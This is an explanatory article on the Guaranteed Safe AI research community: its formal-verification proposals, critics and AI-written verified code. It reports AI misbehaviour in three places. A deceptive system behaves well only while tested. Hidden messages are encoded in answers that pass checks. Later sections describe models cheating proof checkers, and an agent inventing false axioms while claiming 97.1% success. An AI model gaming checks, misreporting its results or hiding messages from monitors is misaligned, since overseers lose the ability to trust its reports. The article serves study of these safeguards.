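# The Guaranteed Safe AI Research Community

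## Formal verification and the two founding papers, 2023 to 2024

Guaranteed Safe AI (GSAI) is a family of proposals for making AI systems safe by mathematical proof rather than by testing alone. A small network of researchers, nonprofits and funders has worked on it since 2023. *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, estimates that the field has 10 to 100 full-time workers. The work matters because testing cannot rule out failures that nobody thought to look for, and people increasingly give AI systems jobs in which a single failure could do great harm.

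### What a proof about a program establishes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or system meets a precise written requirement in every case the requirement covers. Take a function that sorts a list of numbers. The requirement, or specification, might be that for every input list the output is in ascending order. A programmer can satisfy this in one line, with a function that throws the input away and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two items out of order, so the proof is correct, and useless. The specification needs another clause:

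> For every list *xs*: *sort(xs)* is in order, and *sort(xs)* contains the same items as *xs*, each the same number of times.

(The last few words matter. Without them a function could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still pass.)

Insertion sort is one program that meets this specification. It sorts everything after the first item, then inserts the first item where it belongs. The proof needs only two cases. An empty list is already in order. For a longer list, if the program has sorted the rest correctly, inserting the first item keeps the order and adds exactly that item. Adding items one at a time to an empty list can produce any finite list, so these two cases cover infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do.

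For real software, such arguments run to thousands of lines, and people would rather not rely on a human reader to check them. A proof checker is a small trusted program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Writing one is much easier than finding the proofs it checks. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of Metamath, a formal language for mathematics whose checker takes about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Finding a proof means searching a space that grows exponentially with that length. If each step offers two choices, a 40-step proof is one of about a trillion candidates. (Splitting it into two independent 20-step lemmas cuts this to about two million, which is one reason to expect AI that plans its proofs to do well.) A person with a good checker can therefore accept a proof from anyone, including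 an AI they don't trust at all. Most of what follows depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find.

A valid proof does not show that the specification was the right one, or that the real machine behaves as the mathematics assumes. The community uses the term "world-specification gap" for the difference between what a proof's model and specification describe and what happens in reality. For example, if a hospital's software is proven to sort the waiting list by arrival time when it should sort by urgency, the proof is valid but the hospital sees the wrong patient first.

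This gap appears in practice. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me, April 2026) describes how a programmer tested a version of the compression library zlib with automatically generated inputs. This version came with proofs in Lean, a language for writing programs together with machine-checked proofs about them. According to figures that jmason.ie (2026) quotes from the post, the verified code had no memory errors in 105 million runs. The programmer found two bugs, both in areas the proofs didn't cover. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, a danger nobody had written a specification for. The other was a buffer overflow in the unproved C++ code that Lean programs run on. This is a very good result for the proofs, and the bugs are a fair indication of where attackers will go next.

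Formal verification was established and expensive before anyone applied it to AI safety. The Common Criteria, the standard governments use to certify security products, requires mathematical proof at its highest level, as Openwall (2026) notes in a bulletin about a bug in Lean 4. Amazon's AWS Clean Rooms, a data-sharing service, uses a verified component called SampCert to generate the random noise that hides individuals in a dataset. According to Lean (2026), SampCert involved more than 12,000 lines of proof, and its users must still trust the tool that turns the Lean source into runnable code.

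### "Provably safe systems", September 2023

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of the organisation Beneficial AI Research, proposed using this kind of proof to control artificial general intelligence (AGI). They start from security engineering, where a designer assumes a capable attacker and asks what would still hold. They think future attackers will be at least as capable as today's models, and that every AGI will probably hack as well as the best human hackers. This matters even if the AI itself is not malicious. Meta once gave academics access to a language model, and somebody leaked the weights within a week, so anyone could run it for any purpose.

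They consider training a model to behave well valuable but insufficient. They cite a theoretical result that if training weakens an unwanted behaviour without removing it, the model remains vulnerable to adversarial prompts. Evidence that a system is safe does not satisfy them either, because a clever adversary can manufacture it. They rely instead on limits that apply to any intelligence, since no AI can prove a false theorem or break a law of physics. In a talk that December, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) distinguished this from proof in the weak sense of persuading a judge, and said the harm itself should be physically impossible.

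Their plan divides the work into four jobs: discovering the algorithms and knowledge a task needs, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does so. In many fields, machine learning already does the first job better than people. Humans write the specification, with AI helping them notice what they have left out. Coding and proving are slow and laborious for humans, so AI does both, but it may never write the proof checker.

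Machine learning stores its discoveries in neural networks, and Tegmark and Omohundro think large networks are far too messy to prove much about. They propose letting a network learn, then extracting what it has learned and writing that as ordinary code. Networks learn well because training can adjust their parameters smoothly to reduce errors, which a search over all possible programs cannot do. Once training ends, this advantage no longer matters, and ordinary code that computes the same thing should run about as fast. A language model might extract its own knowledge this way, as a physicist can write down how objects fall, but Tegmark and Omohundro worry that such introspection may itself require an AGI, which some researchers would consider too late. Alternatively, another AI could study the trained network from outside, with access to every weight and activation. This would automate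 mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what goes on inside neural networks.

Tegmark's talk included a demonstration, done with Ziming Liu. They trained a small recurrent network, a type that reads its input step by step, to add binary numbers. An automated method then recovered the algorithm as Python code, and they proved in Dafny, another language for verified programs, that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. This shows that the pipeline can work from end to end, but addition is an especially easy case because people have known the algorithm for centuries and can state the specification in a line. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists guaranteed safety by design among its research directions, illustrates the difficulty with a physicist who discovers an algorithm for steering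 rockets. The physicist could typically program that algorithm, but not the image processing by which people recognise their own mothers. If AI systems are like physicists in this respect, extraction will miss some of a network's abilities, making the verified system less capable than the original.

Code produced by this process would carry its own proof. George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in a 1998 thesis. The recipient of a program checks the attached proof before running it, and so doesn't need to trust the sender. Early uses covered modest properties, such as a program never confusing one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the idea to properties that matter for AI safety, starting with easy ones. Nobody can yet write "don't drive humanity extinct" as a formula, but they think it is quite easy to write one saying that nobody gains access to a computer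 without valid credentials, and a proof of that would still be worth having.

None of this helps if an attacker can find a machine that will run unproved code. The plan therefore extends to what they call provably compliant hardware, such as a processor that runs only proof-carrying code. Such hardware would enforce provable contracts, which are rules that a secure device checks before it allows a physical action, much as a blockchain checks the terms of a "smart contract" before it moves money. Meta-contracts would govern how people may change the rules, for example by specifying a voting procedure.

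Their example is a terrorist group that wants to use AGI to make and release a virus. Under the scheme, the design software would not output a molecule without a proof of safety, the data centre would not run uncertified software, the DNA synthesiser would not operate, and the drone meant to spread the virus would not take off. Each device would run its own check, so the group would have to get past every one. They would apply the scheme first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to AI chips, chip factories and their supply chains. They compare it to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the rules.

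Much of this did not exist in 2023, and the paper lists thirteen challenge problems for readers who want to help. Several concern software: fully automatic verification, a large database of programs with specifications and proofs (a need that Tegmark took up in later work on AI-written verified code), methods for proving bounds on probabilities, and automated interpretability. Others concern hardware, such as trustworthy sensors, chips that an inspector can check for hidden flaws, and proofs that a device will detect every physically possible attempt to tamper with it. One asks for rules that keep companies and governments honest. The suggested applications include AI with an expiry date, chips that work only in permitted places, and a kill switch for processors that need a steady supply of short-lived cryptographic tokens, which the issuer can cut off. The hardware problems look by far the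 hardest. For tamper detection, the paper offers only a list of things to sense (temperature, electric fields, acceleration, pressure) and says that the approach should be made formal.

In the paper's subtitle, Tegmark and Omohundro call this approach "the only path to controllable AGI". They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have only finitely many states. So, they reason, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it; a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way, and a malicious one will use it.

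The logic holds for a machine that the axioms describe completely, since one could in principle prove a true safety property by checking the machine's states one at a time. But a machine with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ states, and the theorem does not guarantee a proof that anyone could find or store. Failing to find a proof is therefore much weaker evidence of danger than knowing that none exists. The claim also assumes that people can write down the safety property they actually need, that the axioms describe the physical machine as well as its software, and that every owner of powerful hardware accepts the checks.

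*Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* uses the word "only" in two senses. In places it describes its approach as the only *guaranteed* solution, which is close to true by definition if a guarantee means a proof. Elsewhere it describes the approach as likely the only way to avoid existential risk, which requires that unproved systems keep facing attackers able to break them. Critics later raised several of these points.

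### "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", May 2024

The next paper, a position paper with 17 authors including Omohundro, came out of the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and David Dalrymple attended and found that their separate research plans overlapped considerably. Dalrymple, who goes by davidad and worked at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had already sketched a forerunner called the Open Agency Architecture. Ben Goldhaber, who coordinated the paper with Nora Ammann, recounts its origins in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

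*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) begins with the limits of testing. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of release. An attacker could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect. A deceptive system could recognise that it was being tested and behave well until the test ended. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI developers should be able to state a failure rate and show the reasoning behind it, as bridge engineers can. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

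A Guaranteed Safe AI system gets its quantitative safety guarantee from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that others can check, showing that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. In the paper's formal version, the world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of an AI policy and a world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that value. The system qualifies as Guaranteed Safe if the result falls in a permissible range.

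The model returns a set of distributions when nobody knows the odds, as with human behaviour. No model will predict exactly what a person does, but a model can list a range of possible actions, and the verifier must then show that the AI stays safe under each of them.

For each component Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options by how much safety they would give if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
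|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator, learned from data | Judgement of a pool of humans | Ad hoc testing |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, as a black-box AI interprets it | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests from a template |
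| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify physical law | Formal logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that humans have audited | The same search, with access to internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
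| 7 | – | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Such sampling, aimed first at likely trouble |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known bound on what a finite run has missed |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper limit on the probability of failure, including proof that it is zero |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for humans to read |

The levels do not correspond across columns. A designer can also mix levels within one system, for example by modeling the sensors rigorously and the people nearby more loosely. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

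Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal is towards the bottom of this table, with formal proof and world models derived from physics. *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), which summarises a discussion between Goldhaber and Omohundro, describes it as one strategy within the broader concept. The broader concept requires less certainty than the 2023 paper. A guarantee may be a bound on a probability, or even an estimate that improves with more computation, and it is always relative to a world model that could be wrong.

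The paper gives a calculation for a simple case. Suppose a proof shows that an AI keeps to its specification for *n* steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then one should believe that the AI will keep to it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000, even though the proof is flawless. This is a good reason to let the AI act only for short periods before somebody verifies it again, as the paper suggests, and to have a monitor that hands over to a simple backup controller when the world stops matching the model. But somebody still has to estimate ε, and the authors expect powerful AI to create situations that nobody has seen before, which makes a model's past accuracy a poor guide to its future errors.

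The papers also disagree about what to do with neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro expect to replace them with readable code before deployment. The 2024 framework lets the network stay opaque, provided that a verifier approves what it does. The paper suggests that this will often be easier, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. It leaves the question open, and counts proofs about extracted strategies as a possible alternative to GSAI. It also replaces the earlier "only path" claim with a portfolio in which testing, interpretability and proof each add a layer of protection, although it still holds that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for the most dangerous systems.

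How much the framework helps depends on the task, and the paper's eight examples vary widely. One is translating a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to lack certain kinds of security flaw, and the world model describes permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Verification experts know how to write both, at least in part. Another example, an AI that stabilises the climate, restates the problem in the framework's terms, with a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem as the specification and a model of the climate under various interventions as the world model.

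"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" acknowledges that broad specifications are hard to write. "Harm" has no agreed boundary, and a measurable proxy for it may diverge from actual harm once a capable system optimises against it. Sometimes it helps to specify the whole system rather than its parts. For example, engineers can write a formula requiring that a car not hit anything, even though nobody can write one for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image.

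World models have remained the least developed component. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents formally analysable world models as a vision for the next generation of systems, with encouraging partial results. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (October 2026) warns that accurate prediction does not make a world model safe to act on, because errors in observation, memory or evaluation can also lead to unsafe decisions and then persist as the model updates.

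Some tasks need hardly any world model. For these, both papers propose computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and chips that stop working outside a permitted area. Dalrymple and colleagues add DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. They call such systems low-hanging fruit and expect them to be useful even if the more ambitious proposals fail.

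## The network that formed and the dispute with its critics, 2023 to 2025

### A small network

Evan Miyazono, an applied physicist, founded the nonprofit Atlas Computing in October 2023, a month after Tegmark and Omohundro published their paper. Atlas raised nearly $1 million, mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, and from Protocol Labs, a technology company where Miyazono had worked closely with Dalrymple. It had no office, and its only staff were Miyazono and the software lead, Daniel Windham. They wanted to build tools that turn old code or plain English into formal specifications. They also planned a competition in forecasting toxicity, as a step towards a specification language for biochemistry. ARIA did not fund Atlas, but Miyazono hoped Atlas's tools would make it easier to find users for whatever Dalrymple's ARIA programme produced.

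The specification tools got funding first. In *Atlas Computing updates*, Miyazono (2025) reported a grant to prototype them, starting with ordinary-language descriptions of cryptography. The philanthropy Schmidt Sciences lists such a tool among its funded projects on its page *Evan Miyazono*. Atlas hired Jason Gross for the ten months of the grant. It also moved its work on tamper-resistant hardware for AI governance into a separate company, Earendil.

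The 2024 position paper took shape at a workshop in Berkeley that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, describes in *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop*. Afterwards, people kept in touch through a public mailing list. By September 2025 the list had 219 conversations, and its archive shows that Miyazono, Quinn Dougherty and Orpheus Lummis had together started 20 of the latest 30.

Dougherty, who had long worked with proof assistants, launched the newsletter *Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* in July 2024 and later renamed it. Omohundro suggested the original name, and Goldhaber reviewed the first issue. In that issue Dougherty complained that the position papers needed a roadmap, ideally with estimates of how many people each task would take, and praised Atlas for writing one. Dougherty also put "(jk)" in the title of the section on funding opportunities, since ARIA was closed to applications,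 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's deadline had passed, and Neel Nanda, who had a budget for grants through the crowdfunding site Manifund, was pessimistic about GSAI.

Lummis began a monthly online seminar in April 2024. The organisers first called it the Provable AI Safety Seminars, then changed the name to reflect a broader subject, according to Horizon Events' *Announcing the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars* (2024). Bengio spoke that year on safety bounds, Omohundro on provable safety, and Louis Jaburi on using interpretability to shorten proofs about a neural network's accuracy. In *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2024 review* (2024), Lummis counted about 230 subscribers and 490 sign-ups for eight talks. People watched the recordings about 900 times for a total of 76 hours, an average of roughly five minutes a view.

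The next year, the seminars had 289 subscribers but only 249 sign-ups for six talks, including one by Clark Barrett of Stanford, according to Horizon Omega's *HΩ 2025 Review*. Volunteers ran Horizon Omega, the Canadian nonprofit that Lummis founded, in 2025. In an appeal on Manifund, Lummis put the live audience at 15 to 25 people and asked for $10,000 to guarantee a talk every month, or $30,000 to add a second organiser, a debate and a community website. The series had received $6,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2024 and nothing in the year before the appeal. By the end of the year, Horizon Omega had secured funding for 2026, and the seminars continued. A talk by Singh, in *Formal Guarantees for Frontier AI*, is on neither year's list. Its event page shows 54 attendees, though this may be the number of sign-ups.

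The network's best-known members met at the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit in San Francisco on 8 and 9 March 2025. Miyazono, Ammann and Goldhaber organised it, the Beneficial AI Foundation paid for it, and the research lab FutureHouse provided the venue. Seven of the nine listed speakers and two of the three organisers had co-written the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. Ammann worked on Dalrymple's programme at ARIA, and Goldhaber had directed FAR.AI's offshoot FAR.Labs since mid-2023, according to FAR.AI's profile *Ben Goldhaber*. The network consisted of a handful of organisers, some eminent co-authors and a few hundred subscribers. Several people filled more than one role, so the number of organisations and events makes the field look bigger than it was.

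### Proofs about symbols

Despite its small size, the network attracted two serious critics. One of them, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, attended the workshop where the position paper was drafted and says he could have been a co-author.

The other, Andrew Dickson, published *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson 2024) in August 2024. The paper uses the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the lander fail. Their proofs did not cover the physical descent or what would happen if a transistor broke. Historically about half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect verification of the software would leave the other 80%. Dickson thinks proofs in general have this limit, because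 they are about symbols and not physical things. Companies have invested heavily in self-driving cars, but none of the cars comes with a proof that it won't crash.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point from a software engineer's perspective. He maintains Hypothesis, a library with around a million users that tests Python programs on randomly generated inputs. He distinguishes four levels, which are properties, specification, implementation and reality. In a lift, for example, one property is that the doors never open between floors. The specification describes how the lift should behave, the implementation is the code in its controller, and reality is the cable, the motor and the doors. Proof can connect the first three, but somebody still has to show that the real lift is like the mathematical one. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model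 only moves the problem to that step. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Nora Ammann answered both critics in early 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but says the model only has to be sound, not exact. A model is sound if everything it implies is true of the real system, even if it leaves a great deal open. For example, a model might imply only that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This is imprecise, but a proof can rely on it as long as the temperature does stay below 50.

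This also answers much of Dickson's complaint about data. He points out that Google scientists needed years and 1.4 petabytes of data to map one-millionth of a human brain, so nobody will soon measure a whole person well enough to simulate one. Exact prediction would need such measurements, but a proof that something stays within limits may not. For example, someone who knows the energy of a frictionless pendulum can prove how high it can swing without knowing where it is now.

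But soundness alone is easy to achieve. A model in which anything can happen next is sound, but nobody could use it to prove an AI safe. A useful model has to rule out enough for the proof to work without ruling out anything that then happens. In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that this is feasible "risible". Her own example gives her little support. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, using three extra springs to stand in for the soft rubber on the bat, and by her account this was good enough to beat most humans. As she acknowledges, nobody has certified how far the springs differ from the rubber, though an engineer can accept that in table tennis.

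### How far an uncertain model weakens a guarantee

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a proof establishes that, if the world model is right, the probability of harm is at most 0.000001. Suppose also that the model is wrong with probability 0.01. The proof does not cover that case, so a cautious person assumes that harm is then certain:

> P(harm) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

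The overall bound on the probability of harm is one in a hundred, although the proof puts it at one in a million within the model. Improving the proof would barely help, because the overall bound would still be one in a hundred even if harm were impossible within the model. Making the model ten times more reliable would cut the bound almost tenfold. The bound therefore depends almost entirely on the unproved estimate that the model is wrong only 1% of the time.

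Martinez Suñe, a computer scientist who later spoke at the seminars, objected that Dickson had misdescribed GSAI as promising failure rates of zero. He is right that the position paper asks only for a bound on the probability of failure. But Dickson had already said that learning that a DNA synthesiser makes a dangerous pathogen at most 1% of the time is much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will, and the illustration ends up at 1%.

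Ammann would add a monitor with a backup controller, as the position paper suggests. If the monitor caught nine in ten model failures in time, the bound would fall to about 0.001. Hatfield-Dodds also likes monitors, but says a real guarantee would make them pointless. This is a reasonable complaint about the word "guaranteed", though slightly unfair, since a guarantee that depends on a model is a good reason to watch the model.

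The 0.01 might be a decent estimate for ordinary circumstances, but an attacker looks for the unusual ones in which the model fails. Omohundro makes this argument against testing, since good test statistics don't stop an adversary from searching for strange inputs. It applies equally to a world model validated by checking its predictions against data. He proposes modeling the attacker too and proving security against every adversary in a given class, which helps if that class includes the actual attackers.

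Dougherty's position fits this arithmetic better than the field's name does. Before GSAI, Dougherty spent a few years telling people that formal verification was not what AI safety needed, mainly in response to those who wanted to write alignment down as a specification and prove an AI correct. GSAI appealed to Dougherty because its proponents treated safety as a matter of degree, with layers like slices of Swiss cheese, each covering some of the holes in the last. How much a layer adds depends on whether its holes line up with those in the others. The monitor above contributes a factor of ten only if it doesn't rely on the same mistaken assumption as the model. Omohundro accepts that people will have to combine proven components in unproven ways for some time, but regards every unproven part as a potential vulnerability.

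### DNA synthesis

The two sides disagreed most sharply over machines that make DNA. Dickson interprets the proposal as a proof that a given sequence is harmless. He argues that predicting what a new virus will do to a person would require simulating the whole body, about 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 the leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds says such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

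Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed this. Under their proposal, a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine cannot make anything else. Nobody then has to formalise what harm means. The proof covers whether a sequence is on the list, which a computer can check, and whether anyone can get round the check, which is hard but is an engineering problem rather than a biological one. The drawback is that a researcher with a new sequence must wait for the board, and the machine will follow the list even if the board has made a mistake.

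Ammann's reply is more ambitious than Omohundro's, which answers the objection by proving something more modest. She suggests comparing every protein that a virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and modelling whether any pair would let the virus in. If none would, the virus cannot infect anyone. The test is cautious, so it would also block some useful gene therapies. It would miss sequences that are dangerous without infecting anyone, such as one that codes for a toxin or, as Dickson mentions, one that someone inserts directly into human cells. Ammann says that her approach is too hard at present, and it depends on biology that nobody has worked out.

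### Specifications, hidden messages and scope

Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small modern neural network, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools, and that proofs which treat its rounded numbers as exact real numbers are irrelevant to the actual network. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, so they would verify what the network proposes to do instead of the network itself. Omohundro calls the component that checks each proposal a gatekeeper.

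The gatekeeper needs a specification, and critics doubt that anyone can write "safe" as a formula for an open environment. Ammann's best answer is a design from control engineering called the black-box simplex architecture. If an AI ran an electrical grid, for example, engineers would keep a simple controller they trust in reserve. The verifier would look about two steps ahead and check that the simple controller could still bring the grid back to safety from there. If it couldn't, the simple controller would take over immediately. The verifier therefore wouldn't have to prove that the AI will keep the grid safe indefinitely. Dickson had complained that any guarantees would hold only for short periods, but this design needs only short ones. It does need a fallback that is known to be safe, which a grid can have, but it is hard to say what that would be for an AI that gives people advice.

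Another worry is that a clever AI could hide a message in answers that pass every check. If there are 1,000 acceptable answers, choosing among them can convey about ten bits. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then either give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter pointed out that the time or energy an AI takes to answer could also carry information. Another asked what fraction of economically valuable work has a unique, verifiable answer. The fraction is probably small. Although sorting a list of numbers has one right answer, infinitely many programs can sort a list correctly, so the rule would exclude most software. Ammann also allows a looser version that limits how much information the choice can carry without requiring a unique answer.

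She considers GSAI unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open, and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She thinks it suits domains with solid science and little chaos, such as grids and supply chains. She therefore concedes Dickson's point about misinformation, which was that a modeller would not even know whose minds to model.

It also leads to perhaps Hatfield-Dodds's best criticism. He says that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that GSAI is feasible, but say that current and near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they argue that it is important. He finds this frustrating even though the two arguments often come from different people. He called the agenda "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration, even if it lost him a bet. A defender replied that the position paper was less than a year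 old and that ARIA was already funding projects that would serve as tests. That was a fair answer in early 2025, but it becomes less convincing as time passes.

### Whether AI would help in time

Dickson expected AI to become good at proving theorems, but he objected that most of the difficulty comes earlier, in building the model and writing the specification. He saw little sign that AI would be disruptively helpful there. He argued that an AGI would be about as capable as a human expert, and experts had already put millions of hours into physics, biology and brain mapping without coming close. He concluded that the help would have to come from a superintelligence, and by then it would be too late.

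The last part of this argument is weak, because several orders of magnitude more expert labour could transform a field even if each expert is no better than the last. The extra labour would matter less in brain mapping, where progress also depends on microscopes and tissue.

Ammann replied that AI could also help with modelling by suggesting parts of a model and finding surprising cases its authors had missed, much as it already helped programmers. She wanted humans to stay in charge of the result, because an AI that wrote the whole model could build its own mistakes, or its own aims, into the standard it would later have to meet. She also cited a rise in theorem-proving success rates on one benchmark, miniF2F, from 26% to 63% in a year. Omohundro thought that OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, might be the event he had been waiting for. They were right about theorem proving,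 which has since progressed faster than most people expected, but Dickson had already granted that point. Progress in proving theorems doesn't show whether AI can produce trustworthy models of hospitals or cities, or whether people can check them.

### Guarantees about software

Nearly all these objections are weaker when the proof is about a program. People designed the programming language and the processor, so they can describe both far more accurately than a human cell. Many programs also share the same compiler, so engineers have many chances to find its faults. If the chance that this foundation is wrong were 0.00001 instead of 0.01, the bound in the illustration would be about 0.000011, and the quality of the proof would start to matter. However, software specifications are still hard to get right.

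What one tries to prove about the program also matters. Proving that it resists attack requires describing only the program and what an attacker can send it, whereas proving that it never harms anything else would also require describing everything outside the program.

Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a machine is the one described in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. A company with an online chatbot could send its customers a valid proof about a different system. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but agrees that people would then have to trust the hardware. The problem is much smaller for proof-carrying code that recipients run themselves, since they need to trust only their own machine.

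Omohundro thinks that proving ordinary software correct should not take an AI much work. A competent programmer already has an argument in mind for why the code works, and formal proofs tend to be four to ten times as long as informal ones, so formalizing a correct argument takes only modest extra work. Omohundro says nobody should deploy code where it could hurt people if its programmer has no such argument.

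The critics accept much of this. Dickson wants more verified code in power plants and water treatment works, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software. But Hatfield-Dodds doubts that this can replace work on AI safety, because explicit programs won't match machine learning at what it does best, and because anyone can turn an AI tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next. Omohundro answers that his scheme allows machine learning, as long as an AI must prove its solutions before they take effect. The scheme would be simplest to enforce if powerful AI needed enormous data centres, but he worries that models small enough to run on a phone may soon be able to do harm.

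Ammann regards software security as one of the main reasons to pursue GSAI. She argued that an AI that finds bugs helps attackers as much as defenders, whereas software proven secure could end the contest between them. She cited seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, as evidence that this is possible, though such work had so far been too laborious to do widely. Hatfield-Dodds agreed that better software security would be great, but said it was "not really an AI safety agenda", later adding that it could be part of one. Another commenter saw a closer connection, arguing that a company's efforts to make and use a powerful model safely may do little good if a hostile state can steal it, and that no leading lab was then close to being able to stop such a theft.

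## AI-written programs with machine-checked proofs, from 2025

Omohundro had claimed that proving ordinary software correct should take an AI little work. This prediction was testable, and by 2025 much of the network was betting that AI could replace the people who do such proofs by hand. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, illustrates how much work the manual approach takes. In its story, aliens will destroy humanity unless it delivers a verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. Galois calls such a task "merely expensive". Governments fill warehouses with mathematicians and succeed, because people have verified a compiler before and know how.

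### How the loop works

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) popularised the term "vericoding" in *A benchmark for vericoding*. It means using AI to generate code from a formal specification, together with a proof that the code meets the specification. They contrast it with "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program in ordinary language and gets code that may have bugs. The team came from the Beneficial AI Foundation (BAIF) and MIT, and included Tegmark and Dougherty.

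One of their tasks is to add two binary numbers, as in Tegmark's 2023 demonstration. The model receives a Lean file that defines a valid list of binary digits and the number that each list stands for. The file also contains a function, *add*, with no body, and a theorem with no proof:

> If *a* and *b* are valid lists of binary digits, then *add(a, b)* is a valid list, and its value is the value of *a* plus the value of *b*.

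The model fills both gaps. A script searches its answer for known ways of cheating, and then the proof checker runs on the whole file. If either finds a problem, the model gets the error messages and tries again. It may change the program as well as the proof, which helps because some correct programs are much easier to verify than others. The task counts as unsolved after five failed attempts, or ten for a hard set of problems on very large numbers.

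Once the checker accepts the file, the program cannot give the wrong sum for any pair of valid lists, however long. But the theorem does not cover speed. A program that added by counting up one at a time would satisfy it, but would take longer than the age of the universe to add some 100-digit binary numbers.

A model can also cheat by leaving a proof marked as unfinished, which Lean and Verus both allow, or by replacing the theorem with one that is trivially true. Bursuc and colleagues blocked both tricks. They also anticipated that a model might open a comment in one gap and close it in the next, so that the checker would ignore the specification in between, but no model did this.

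Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, describe an early version of their system, CryptoProver, that reported success on 97.1% of the proof obligations in a cryptographic library. An audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the AI agent had invented, all but one of them false, and that another five had broken proofs elsewhere in the library. The prompt prohibited both, but the only rule enforced by a program was that the specification must not change. That rule held through all 451 rounds.

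They traced the inventions to long sessions, in which the model kept rereading its earlier work. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45. CryptoProver now runs eight automatic checks, one of which stops the agent from copying the original proof from the project's version history. A person can still accept a proof from an AI they don't trust, as Tegmark and Omohundro hoped, but only if the AI cannot change the specification, the axioms or the checker.

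### What the benchmarks measured

The network's first large benchmark, FVAPPS, appeared in February 2025 in *Proving the Coding Interview* (Dougherty and Mehta, 2025). Dougherty and Mehta took job-interview programming puzzles and generalised their tests into Lean theorems. This produced 4,715 samples, 1,083 of which passed stricter quality control. Anthropic's Sonnet proved 30% of the 406 theorems in 100 random samples, and Google's Gemini proved 18%.

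Some FVAPPS theorems are very weak. *CLEVER* (2025), a rival benchmark, reproduces an FVAPPS puzzle about the smallest number of coins a candidate must spend to win every vote. The puzzle's theorems require only that the answer is never negative, never exceeds the sum of all the prices, and is zero in two special cases, so a program that always returns zero satisfies them all.

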